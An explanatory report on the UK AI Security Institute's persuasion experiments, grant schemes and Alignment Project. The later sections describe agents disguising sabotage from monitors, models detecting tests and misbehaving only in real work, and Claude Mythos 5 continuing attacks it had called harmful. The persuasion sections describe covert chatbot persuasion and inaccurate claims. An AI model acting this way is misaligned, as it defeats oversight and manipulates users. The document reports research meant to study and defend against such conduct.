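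The institute proposed core principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025. In May 2025 it added an example *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In such a case, seven hours of expert work would be only one piece of evidence. A developer would also have to estimate how many people could do that work, how likely it was to catch them first, and how much damage they could do with the answers.

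## Experiments on how well AI persuades people

Safeguards against misuse do little to prevent political persuasion, since a chatbot that argues for a higher state pension age is not obviously breaking any rule. The institute has therefore run large experiments on how much such arguments change people's opinions. In its best-known study, a conversation with an AI model moved opinions by an average of about 9 points on a 100-point scale. In a later study, AI persuaded people more than champion debaters did. Other researchers then found that a chatbot that inserted arguments into people's everyday use of it for eight weeks changed their opinions very little.

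### How the *Science* study measured persuasion

The best-known study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Science* in December 2025. It reports three experiments by the institute and four universities. The participants were English-speaking adults in the UK, recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Hackenburg and colleagues counted 76,977 participants across the three experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, put the number at more than 42,000, perhaps because many people took part more than once.

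Researchers randomly assigned each person a political issue from a list of 707, balanced between left-wing and right-wing positions. They also randomly chose which of 19 models the person talked to and which of eight strategies the model used, such as storytelling or presenting facts. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, among the most advanced of the time. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

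Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 on three questions, before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference between the average final rating of those who talked to a persuasive model and that of the control group. If the first group ended at 60 and the control group at 51, the effect would be 9 points. The control group matters because people may answer differently the second time even if nobody has argued with them.

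The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. They were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

### Training and facts mattered more than size

The table shows how much each change added to a model's effect.

| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Reward model, open-weight models | 2.32 |
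| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Further training on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 |

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 possible replies and the reward model selected one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, as large as that of a commercial version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

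Achieving a gain of 2.32 points through model size alone would take about 29 times the computing power. Multiplying computing power by *k* gives an expected gain of 1.59 × log₁₀(*k*) points, so *k* = 10^(2.32/1.59) ≈ 29. Because the 1.59 is uncertain, the multiple could be anywhere from 12 to 150. Even 12 times is far beyond most political groups, whereas many could run a small model with a reward model.

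Larger commercial models were not reliably more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points, although the two were thought to be the same size. The March version also beat GPT-4.5, which was probably much larger.

The instruction to use facts raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Simply telling the model to be persuasive worked better than two established campaigning methods, appealing to the listener's moral values and asking at length about the listener's views before arguing. Each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. This is weaker evidence than the effect of the instruction, because the researchers randomised the instructions but not the number of claims, and an instruction can also change a model's tone.

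Personal information added less than a point to the AI's persuasive effect with every method the team tried. This is evidence against the common fear that AI will win votes by tailoring its arguments to each voter.

### More persuasive, less accurate

A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and judged 81% of them more accurate than not. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, so a typical conversation contained around ten inaccurate claims instead of two.

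AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that keeps producing facts eventually runs out of reliable ones. On this view, errors are a side effect of making many claims and do not themselves persuade anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the idea by telling one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. The test was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from all the conditions together, where inaccurate claims had no extra persuasive effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

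The trade-off may also be avoidable. Further training on persuasive conversations made the open-weight models 4.9 points more accurate and no less persuasive. The accuracy ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84), but all 198 messages in that check came from one version of GPT-4o.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI with people who are good at arguing. The team, again mostly from the institute and Oxford, ran 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people without telling them whether their partner was human. Most of the conversations were about ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy.

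AI was more persuasive than the 56 debaters, even though they chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000. All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
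| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance.

Slowing the AI down was far more effective. It normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could deliver, which fits the *Science* study, rather than from a better way of arguing.

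The chat software may have exaggerated this advantage, because people could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. Campaign staff with a stock of ready answers would reply faster than the debaters did, and a canvasser on a doorstep can also use voice and facial expression.

The final experiment measured donations. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, participants could give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from Appco UK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 17p and the canvassers raised it by 6p, which is the basis for the headline that AI was nearly three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 13p. The 11p difference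 between the AI and the canvassers is more precise, with a range of 6p to 15p. In a revised version of the paper, the AI's gain is 21p and the ratio is more than three.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour. A model's effect on people's attitudes did not reliably predict its effect on their behaviour, and conversations packed with information worked less well. In the donation experiment, the team therefore told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve.

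### What voters learn from chatbots

In all these experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade. The institute separately studied people who ask chatbots about elections, who usually just want information. It found that 32% of chatbot users in the UK had used one to research the 2024 general election. The share of all voters must have been smaller, since many people did not use chatbots.

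In the experimental part of the research, chatbots and web searches changed people's political knowledge by about the same amount. AISI summarised the research in a September 2025 post, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, and Luettgau and colleagues published it in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026. The result suggests that the instructions given to the models contributed substantially to the errors in the *Science* study. But it is an average, so a chatbot could match a search engine overall and still mislead people on a particular question.

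### How long the effects last

One month after the first experiment in the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In September 2026, the June study's researchers contacted their participants again, typically five to ten months after the conversations about policy. By then the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 15% of the original. The human persuaders' effects had also faded, and the team could no longer detect any effect on donations.

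If opinions had kept reverting at the first month's rate, only about 1% of the effect would have remained after five months. A small part of the effect may therefore last much longer than the rest. However, the two studies used different models and issues, and the people who answered a follow-up survey may not be typical. Fading matters less if a campaign reaches voters in the last week before an election. Neither study tested whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect.

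### Getting people to listen

The participants had agreed to take part and expected payment, about £12 an hour in the June study. Those in the *Science* study could leave after two exchanges for the same fee but stayed for seven on average, so many must have found the conversation interesting. Even so, people usually give a political message much less attention. Paid participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. A control group does not fully solve this, because only the people who talked to a persuasive model knew which answer it was arguing for. But a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain an effect that was still visible a month later.

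*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation.

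The 21 points are not directly comparable with the institute's results, because they come from a question with two possible answers rather than a scale from 0 to 100. Velez and colleagues also reported the effect of the open conversation as 0.36 standard deviations. If ratings on the institute's scale had a standard deviation of 28 points (an invented but plausible figure), that effect would be about 10 points, close to the *Science* average. The two teams therefore seem to have found similar effects when people argue with a chatbot.

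The covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which may be indistinguishable from zero. If the three groups were equal in size and the analysis did not adjust for earlier views, the margin of error would be about 0.09 either way. Even the top of that range is a third of the effect of one open conversation. The small effect may reflect how seldom people discuss economic policy with a chatbot as much as any weakness in its arguments. Velez and colleagues concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

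The cost of reaching people also narrows AI's advantage. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes the cost of getting a voter's attention as well as the cost of changing the voter's mind. Simon reported its estimates as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for chatbots and $100 for traditional campaigning, a saving that is useful to a campaign but not revolutionary.

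Tadepalli (2026) went further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that there is no evidence of the laboratory effect in the real world. Covert persuasion would be hard to spot, so the lack of evidence is not conclusive. AISI acknowledged in December 2025 that there was little sign of anyone using such systems maliciously at scale, and that people might not choose to discuss politics at length with a chatbot outside a survey.

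### How far outsiders can check the work

These studies are much easier to check than the pooled scores of unnamed models in the Trends Report. *Science* and *PNAS Nexus* sent the work to independent reviewers before publishing it. In the *Science* study and the June study, the researchers released their code and registered their main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards. They also named the models and gave the release months of the two versions of GPT-4o.

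In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. This study, the cost estimates and the eight-week experiment are independent of the institute, but not of one another, because Kalla worked on all three.

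Open publication also lets readers see how claims change. The revised version of the June study has a narrower title, which limits the finding to "text-based dialogue", and adds a follow-up survey showing how far the effects had faded. The institute withheld most of the transcripts and published only 24 as examples. It did so because transcripts often contain personal details, and because someone could use transcripts labelled with their effect on opinion to train a more persuasive model. The second risk is serious because the *Science* study had used such data to build its reward model.

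## Grants for systemic safety, the Challenge Fund and the evaluation bounty

Between October 2024 and August 2025, the institute took applications for three schemes that pay outsiders to do their own research: grants for "systemic safety", a bounty for new tests of AI agents, and a Challenge Fund for research on AI security. The systemic safety grants are the best documented, with 20 named winners sharing at most £4 million. The government had offered up to £8.5 million, and it is unclear what happened to the rest.

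### Protecting what surrounds the model

Systemic safety means protecting the institutions and infrastructure that people are building AI into, such as hospitals, courts and power grids. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a guide for applicants, contrasts this with model safety, which means making the models themselves safer through testing and technical fixes.

The institute's usual hacking tests, for example, measure how much a model could help an attacker. A systemic study would examine how vulnerable a hospital's network is to an AI-assisted attack and how hospital staff could defend it, perhaps with AI of their own. To address fake images, the government suggested working on the platforms that spread them instead of the models that generate them.

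Some of these risks could arise even if every model did what its owner wanted. Suppose several shops let AI agents set their prices, and each agent learns that undercutting the others only starts a price war. Prices might stay high even though nobody told the agents to collude. A test of one model in a sandbox would be unlikely to reveal this. The AI Security Institute listed how different models interact "in the wild" among the subjects it wanted researchers to study.

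### From the Seoul summit to 20 awards

The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced the programme on 22 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley Park meeting. According to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, it would be led by Christopher Summerfield, a research director at the institute, and Shahar Avin, on secondment from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) describes a plan for the institute to make around 20 exploratory grants and later invite "more substantial proposals".

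Applications for the systemic safety grants opened on 15 October 2024, after a change of government. The first phase was worth £4 million, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. Universities, businesses, charities and public bodies could apply for up to £200,000 each. The project lead had to work in the UK, but up to 30% of a grant could go to partners abroad. The institute wanted research on dangers likely to appear within two to five years.

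The programme received more than 300 applications. If every applicant had asked for the maximum, the requests would have totalled more than £60 million, or 15 times the money available. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, over 150 outside reviewers narrowed the applications to a shortlist of 82. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then assessed the shortlist, and the institute made the final choice, selecting fewer than one applicant in 15.

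The government named the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI, as a delivery partner in May 2024. By October, the partners running the competition were two parts of the national funding agency, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK. Turing researchers later won one of the grants, which could have been a conflict of interest if the institute had still been helping to run the scheme.

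The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants* gave 5 February 2025 as the start of the granting period, but the institute did not announce the winners until 3 April.

### The other £4.5 million

Twenty awards of £200,000 cost at most £4 million, leaving at least £4.5 million of the original £8.5 million. In October 2024 the government promised to release the remaining money "in due course as further phases are launched". The institute told applicants it expected to use the results of the first phase to decide what to fund in the second.

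There is no obvious record of that second phase. In mid-2025 the AI Security Institute said applications had closed and the 20 projects were under way, but it did not mention another round. Its list of organisational posts up to February 2026 includes the call and the awards but no later phase. The government had announced "up to" £8.5 million in May 2024, but in October it dropped "up to" and gave the fund's total as £8.5 million. It may have spent the remainder elsewhere or never allocated it.

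The money may have gone to the Challenge Fund, which was worth £5 million and opened a month before the institute announced the systemic awards. The fund covered some of the same topics, including the protection of critical infrastructure. But the government did not connect the two sums when it launched the fund, and similar amounts are weak evidence of a transfer.

The lack of a second phase also makes the first harder to judge. The institute's two main criteria for the first phase's success were finding promising directions for larger grants and building a shared understanding of systemic safety. Without larger grants, researchers can still find a promising direction, but they have to look elsewhere for the money to pursue it.

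### Four of the projects

Universities led 17 of the 20 projects, including three at Oxford. The Alan Turing Institute, the Health and Safety Executive and Newton's Tree, a health technology company, led the other three. The AI Security Institute published the projects' titles and a short account of the themes, but no budgets or research plans.

Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi at Oxford proposed to study agents that work through a computer's operating system, for example by opening files and running programs. Their title lists "Formulations, Evaluations, and Certification", so the team would have to define what safe behaviour means for such an agent, test for it and certify it. Certification is the hardest part. A test measures the failure rate in the cases tested, while a certificate in the strict sense guarantees that failures stay within a limit under stated conditions. Such a guarantee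 would be valuable because every model in the Gray Swan competition broke its rules at least once on every type of task.

At the Turing, Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell chose to study disinformation during security incidents. After a terrorist attack, for example, people want news before officials have reliable facts, and a convincing fake could send a crowd to the wrong address. The AI Security Institute's persuasion experiments measured how much a chatbot changes one person's opinion, so they provide little information about this danger, which depends on how false material spreads and how quickly police, platforms and officials respond.

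Carl Macrae at Nottingham studied how to investigate AI failures so that other organisations can learn from them. Aviation has an established system for this, in which independent investigators publish their findings after a crash. The institute's July 2026 incident showed why AI needs one, because the two organisations involved wrote the detailed analyses themselves.

Martin Thomson and Richard Waine led SAFEHAZ, a project on the safe use of AI in high-hazard workplaces. It brought together Emlyn Square and the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The project has an unusually short route to practical use because the regulator could put useful findings into its own guidance, while a university team would first have to persuade a regulator or a company to adopt them.

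The institute expected "crucial insights" from the projects within 12 months, so most of the grants should have ended by spring 2026. It had not reported the 20 teams' findings in its organisational posts up to February 2026. This is unsurprising, since the grants were just finishing then and academic papers often appear a year or more after the work.

### The Challenge Fund

The government opened the £5 million Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after it renamed the institute. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* placed a new emphasis on national security. The fund would support research on protecting critical systems, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human oversight. Universities and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply for grants of £50,000 to £200,000, so the full fund could pay for 25 to 100 projects.

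The government promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks, but the fund's rules allowed for 28 to 30. The institute had up to 12 weeks to shortlist an application. Applicants would then typically spend four to six weeks developing a full proposal, and the institute had another 12 weeks to decide. The government seems to have taken the first-stage deadline as the deadline for the whole process.

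The payment terms were also a poor fit for small organisations. Under the original rules in the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, a team was normally paid only after it had finished the project and the institute had approved a final evaluation report. A small charity would have had to find months of salaries elsewhere. After three months, the institute responded to complaints from potential applicants by switching to monthly payments in arrears and clarifying its guidance on costs. The AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* mentions over a hundred applications by then.

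Institute staff helped shortlisted applicants refine their proposals, which the institute then judged. This probably made the research more useful to the institute's own teams. It also gave the institute more control than it had over the systemic grants, for which outsiders did most of the sorting. An applicant might reasonably have hesitated to propose research showing that one of the institute's tests was badly designed.

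The fund closed on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts. Thirty weeks later is the end of February 2026. The notice lists a start date of 1 April 2026, which is consistent with that, but it lists the same day as the end date, so the date may be a placeholder. A year-long project that began in April 2026 would still be running in December, so a lack of published results by then would not be a sign of failure.

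No list of winners appears to be public, which is harder to explain, since the institute named every recipient of the systemic grants within two months of the planned start. Without names, outsiders cannot look for the research or find out how much of the £5 million the institute spent.

### The evaluation bounty

In November 2024 the institute offered to buy tests and software from anyone who could build them. It wanted new evaluations of autonomous agents, such as a test of whether an AI system could replicate itself across the internet. It also wanted better scaffolds, which had to be written as solvers for Inspect so that the institute could run them on its existing tests.

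The AI Security Institute judged entries in two stages. Entrants first submitted a design. Those whose evaluation designs were accepted received £2,000 for computing costs and had until 15 March 2025 to build the evaluation, with feedback from staff. The institute expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task. At those rates, a task would take 15 to 150 hours. Most of the payment depended on the finished product meeting the institute's criteria.

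The institute did not give the number of entrants in its call, but it extended the deadline by two weeks because of "higher-than-expected interest". Some of that interest came from newcomers. The blog post *Getting started with model evaluations* (2024) is by someone who came to the bounty while taking an introductory course in AI safety and used the bounty's criteria as a guide. A newcomer could hardly have competed for a £200,000 grant, because applicants needed an employer able to receive public money.

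The institute said the bounty would contribute directly to its tests of future models. It is unclear who won or whether any entry was added to the test suite. RepliBench, which came out a month after the final deadline, measures the ability the institute had used as its example. It may include a bounty entry, or the institute may only have been working on the subject already and wanted more tests of the same kind.

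### Small awards and short terms

The terms of the three schemes differed in ways that affect what each could produce.

| | Systemic grants | Evaluation bounty | Challenge Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | November 2024 | March 2025 |
| Who could lead | UK organisations, including businesses | Individuals and organisations | Universities and non-profits worldwide |
| Usual payment | Up to £200,000 | £3,000 to £15,000 per task | £50,000 to £200,000 |
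| Applications | Over 300 | No figure in the call | Over 100 in three months |

Small grants suited a field as new as systemic safety. The institute wanted to "crowdsource ideas" and reach research groups it knew little about. When a funder can't tell which ideas are promising, it is likely to learn more from 20 small grants than from four large ones. The first phase cost no more than about 6% of the institute's annual budget of £66 million.

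Once a university has added its overheads, £200,000 pays for perhaps only one or two researchers for a year, and hiring them can take months of that year. A team studying how a hospital uses AI also needs permission from the hospital, and usually from an ethics committee, before it can collect data. Seven of the 20 projects had to divide the money between two or more organisations. By comparison, The Alignment Project, the institute's larger fund for alignment research, awarded an average of about £450,000.

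Rapid progress in AI can also make research obsolete quickly. In early 2026, the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete was growing almost sixfold a year. A project that measured one agent's weaknesses in spring 2025 could have been out of date by the time it was written up. Research on how to investigate accidents or train workers should age more slowly, because it depends less on what a particular model can do. A 12-month limit is therefore a bigger problem for institutional research, which might be worth most in the long run, than for technical studies, which should be finished quickly anyway.

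The institute chose breadth over depth, funding projects in telecoms, driverless vehicles, finance, law, medicine, local government and wearable devices, mostly one in each. The main exception is cooperation among AI agents, which three teams studied, at Edinburgh, Leeds and King's College London. But if the team studying judges and AI agents reaches a surprising conclusion, no other team in the programme can check it.

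Not every grant fits the institute's definition of systemic safety. Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang at Oxford won one for "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model". Chang is a philosopher who argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal either. For example, a council might be torn between a library and a swimming pool. If the two were equal in value, an extra £100 for the library should settle the matter. Usually it doesn't, so they were not equal. An AI system that gives every option a single score cannot represent this, and will recommend whichever scores slightly higher. The project is more about how to design a decision-making system than how to protect a hospital or a power grid from one.

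### How far results can be credited to the money

The terms of the systemic grants should make their results easy to find. Researchers keep the rights to their work but must make every reasonable effort to share what they learn and must release any software under an open-source licence. Under the bounty, by contrast, the institute offered to buy or license scaffolds for its own use, so a successful one might never become public.

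A paper by a grant winner does not show that the grant made a difference, because many winners already led research groups with other sources of money and might have written the paper anyway. The Challenge Fund asked for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", but applicants have an incentive to say this about their own proposals.

The institute could better estimate how many projects depended on its grants by checking what happened to the applicants it turned down. In the systemic competition, 62 shortlisted proposals did not win. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20 of those teams, about a third, found money elsewhere and went ahead. If the same share of winners would have done so, about six of the 20 funded projects would have happened without the institute, and the grants would deserve credit for the other 14. Even 14 may be too high, because other funders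 might also have liked the proposals that the panel and the institute liked best.

The competition may also have included a small natural experiment. The institute reserved the right to use "partial randomisation", or choosing among some of the applications by lot, when drawing up the shortlist. If it did, chance alone decided which of those teams reached the panel, and the two groups could be compared without the worry that one was simply better. The comparison would still be weak, because only about a quarter of the shortlist received a grant.

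Public claims about the funding have so far been about demand more than results. Beaumont wrote in December 2025 that the institute's programmes for outside researchers had attracted "thousands of proposals". The published counts for the systemic grants and the Challenge Fund total just over 400, so most of those proposals must have gone to other programmes or arrived after June 2025.

The institute should already hold better evidence, because its programme officers met the systemic grant holders regularly and the Challenge Fund required progress updates against agreed measures. Publishing a summary of this evidence would let outsiders see which projects produced a tool or finding that somebody used. For the bounty, it would be enough to disclose how many of the tests the institute bought are now in its suite, which it could do without revealing their content.

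## The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, the institute's largest grant fund, pays outside researchers to work on alignment and on ways to control AI systems that are not aligned. The maximum grant is usually £1 million, five times the limit for the systemic safety grants. The fund began in July 2025 with over £15 million and had grown to over £27 million by February 2026, when the institute announced 60 awards. The institute planned a second round for that summer, but by August it no longer expected to hold one in 2026.

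### Backers and advisers

The UK government announced the fund on 30 July 2025 in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, two British public research funders, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute joined in February 2026, along with several smaller charitable and investment funds.

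Grants start at £50,000. Amazon also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, because experiments on large models cost more than most universities can afford. Private investors could invest in alignment start-ups, though the institute mentioned no such investment when it announced the first awards.

Backers keep some control over how their money is spent and may set their own contract terms. CIFAR, a Canadian research funder, reserved its contribution of up to $1 million for work in Canada. Four Canadian researchers received grants, including Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, whose institute, Amii (2026), reported that their money came through CIFAR's own programme.

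Seven advisers guide the fund's research priorities. Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser have both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. The others include Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, and Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist at New York University.

### Two research areas

AISI's *Our priority research areas* challenges researchers to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and to design systems that do not try. It divides these two challenges into questions for different disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical.

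Computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires, is near the theoretical end. One of its uses in alignment is *debate*, a method in which two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge, who may be a person. Suppose one system states the total of 1,024 payments, but the judge has time to check only one payment. The system must first give a total for each half of the list. If the overall total is wrong, at least one half's total must be wrong too, and the opposing system identifies it. They divide that half again, and after ten rounds a single payment remains for the judge to check. A list of a million payments would need 20 rounds.

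Most questions do not divide so neatly into parts. An opponent may suspect that a long argument for the safety of some software is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. A grantee would therefore try to identify the problems for which an honest system can win the debate without needing far more computing power than a dishonest one. Even if the grantee succeeded, training might never produce systems that play the honest strategy. Resolution, a non-profit founded by former institute staff and other researchers, calls debate "useless" if practical training cannot reach the safe outcome.

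Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists empirical studies of AI monitoring and red-teaming. An agent might, for example, make 10,000 changes to a company's software in a week, of which staff can inspect 100. If they choose at random, a single harmful change has a 1% chance of being inspected. A second AI model could instead rank the changes by how suspicious they look. A grantee could study how often such a monitor would catch an agent that knows about it and tries to make its sabotage look ordinary.

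Researchers study this with a game in which one team designs the defences and another attacks them. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, recalled in *Reflections on AISI* that no developer had such defences when the institute began this work. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced broadly similar monitors.

### Choosing 60 projects

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7.5% of applications, a success rate similar to that of the systemic safety grants. The winners were in eight countries.

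Under the timetable in AISI's *How to apply*, applicants had until 10 September 2025 to submit a short proposal and would hear the result a week later. If the institute kept to that schedule, its staff had little time to compare more than 800 proposals from fields as different as economics and cryptography. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with a member of staff. A panel that did not include that staff member assessed the full proposal. The institute aimed to tell applicants its decisions by 19 November, but the government did not announce the awards until 20 February 2026.

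### Was the £27 million available or awarded?

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* first described the £27 million as "available" in February. In a written answer on 5 March, Narayan described a consortium "distributing up to £27m", which meant that some of the money could still pay for later rounds.

By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* reported that over £27 million "were awarded to over 60 projects" in the first round. This is the best figure because it is the latest and the only one that describes what the round awarded. It also fits OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which said the company's contribution would fund more projects "in the current round". The earlier statements were not wrong, since money can be available before a funder awards it.

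The mean award was therefore about £450,000. This is the amount promised, much of which researchers will receive later because the institute normally pays monthly, after they have done the work. The mean may also include some computing credits, though CIFAR described these as additional to the original £15 million. If the £27 million included all £5 million of credits, the mean cash award would be about £370,000.

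### Four funded projects

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Bengio, won a grant for a system called Scientist AI. One part of the system records where each piece of training text came from and how far to trust it, so the model can tell "this is true" from "someone wrote this". In another part, one component proposes explanations and a second checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language, which people can read. LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency to pursue goals as possible, hoping to reduce the risk of deception. Bengio also advises the fund, which raises a question about conflicts of interest. The institute did not say in its announcement whether he took part in the decision.

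The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying *mechanism design*, which studies how to set rules so that people or systems with their own aims and private information still behave as the designer wants. One of their subjects is memory, since a developer can make an AI system forget. In an invented example, a badly aligned agent gains 1 point by misbehaving in real work but loses 20 by misbehaving in a test, because its developer retrains it. If one task in ten is a test and the agent cannot tell which, misbehaving gains it 0.9 points on average and loses it 2, so it does better to behave. An agent that remembers past tests might learn to recognise them and misbehave only in real work, and making it forget could restore the deterrent.

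In September 2026, Bergemann, Morris and Andrew Koh published *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. Its title closely matches that of the funded project, but this does not prove that the grant paid for it. At least one later paper on the economics of AI agents, *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), cites it.

A third project studies whether models can detect when they are being tested, as GPT-6 Astra often did in the institute's simulations. If they can, the deterrent in the example above fails. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen reported that the grant would support five researchers full time for two years. That is several times the research time a systemic safety grant could fund, and the work should continue until about early 2028.

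Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on *optimisers*, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. A conventional optimiser behaves like a ball that rolls downhill and loses speed to friction until it settles in a valley. It usually finds a good valley, but researchers cannot easily predict which one. Energy Conserving Descent, a method by Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca, removes the friction, so the ball keeps moving and its likely position follows a known probability distribution. The team will test whether this works at a useful scale. It also hopes to steer training towards aligned solutions, which is much harder because it requires first knowing how those solutions differ from the others.

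### A result on alignment training

The most detailed result so far comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a training method that AI companies use. The paper acknowledges funding from the Alignment Project and from Coefficient Giving, the American philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Most of the team works at Arcadia Impact, the non-profit that helped launch Inspect Evals.

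In *alignment midtraining*, a developer takes a model trained on general text and trains it further on documents about how it should behave, before fine-tuning it on example answers. The developer hopes the model will absorb principles and apply them in situations the examples do not cover.

Baines and colleagues tested this on an invented job, choosing a ship for a trading run. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both groups on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and profit led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the two conflicted. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, followed the motive in its midtraining documents.

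| Motive in midtraining | All examples fit both motives | 2% of examples favour the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximise profit | 92% | 46% |

The 2% amounted to 164 examples. They contained at most about 80,000 tokens, compared with 190 million in the midtraining, yet they reversed the model's usual choice. In conversation, the charter-trained model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so someone who only interviewed it would have missed the change. Claude Mythos 5 similarly acted against its own statements when it continued attacks it had called harmful.

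Midtraining also did little to teach rules that the examples left out. In another experiment, the team gave examples of only five of the charter's seven rules. Midtraining raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two from 19% to 53%, but for Gemma 27B, a smaller model, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. The benefit shrank further when the team replaced demonstrations of those two rules in the midtraining documents with general descriptions. This is a serious weakness because developers cannot demonstrate every situation a powerful AI system will meet.

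The results may not apply fully to commercial models, because the task was artificial, the fine-tuning was much shorter than a company's, and companies do not publish their exact methods. Baines and colleagues concluded that the public evidence does not support confidence that midtraining can solve the hardest alignment problems. That is a useful finding seven months after the awards, even if the companies' private versions work better.

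### The missing second round

The government and the institute said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer, and the institute's website still listed that date in March. By August, the institute had stated on its website, without giving a reason, that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

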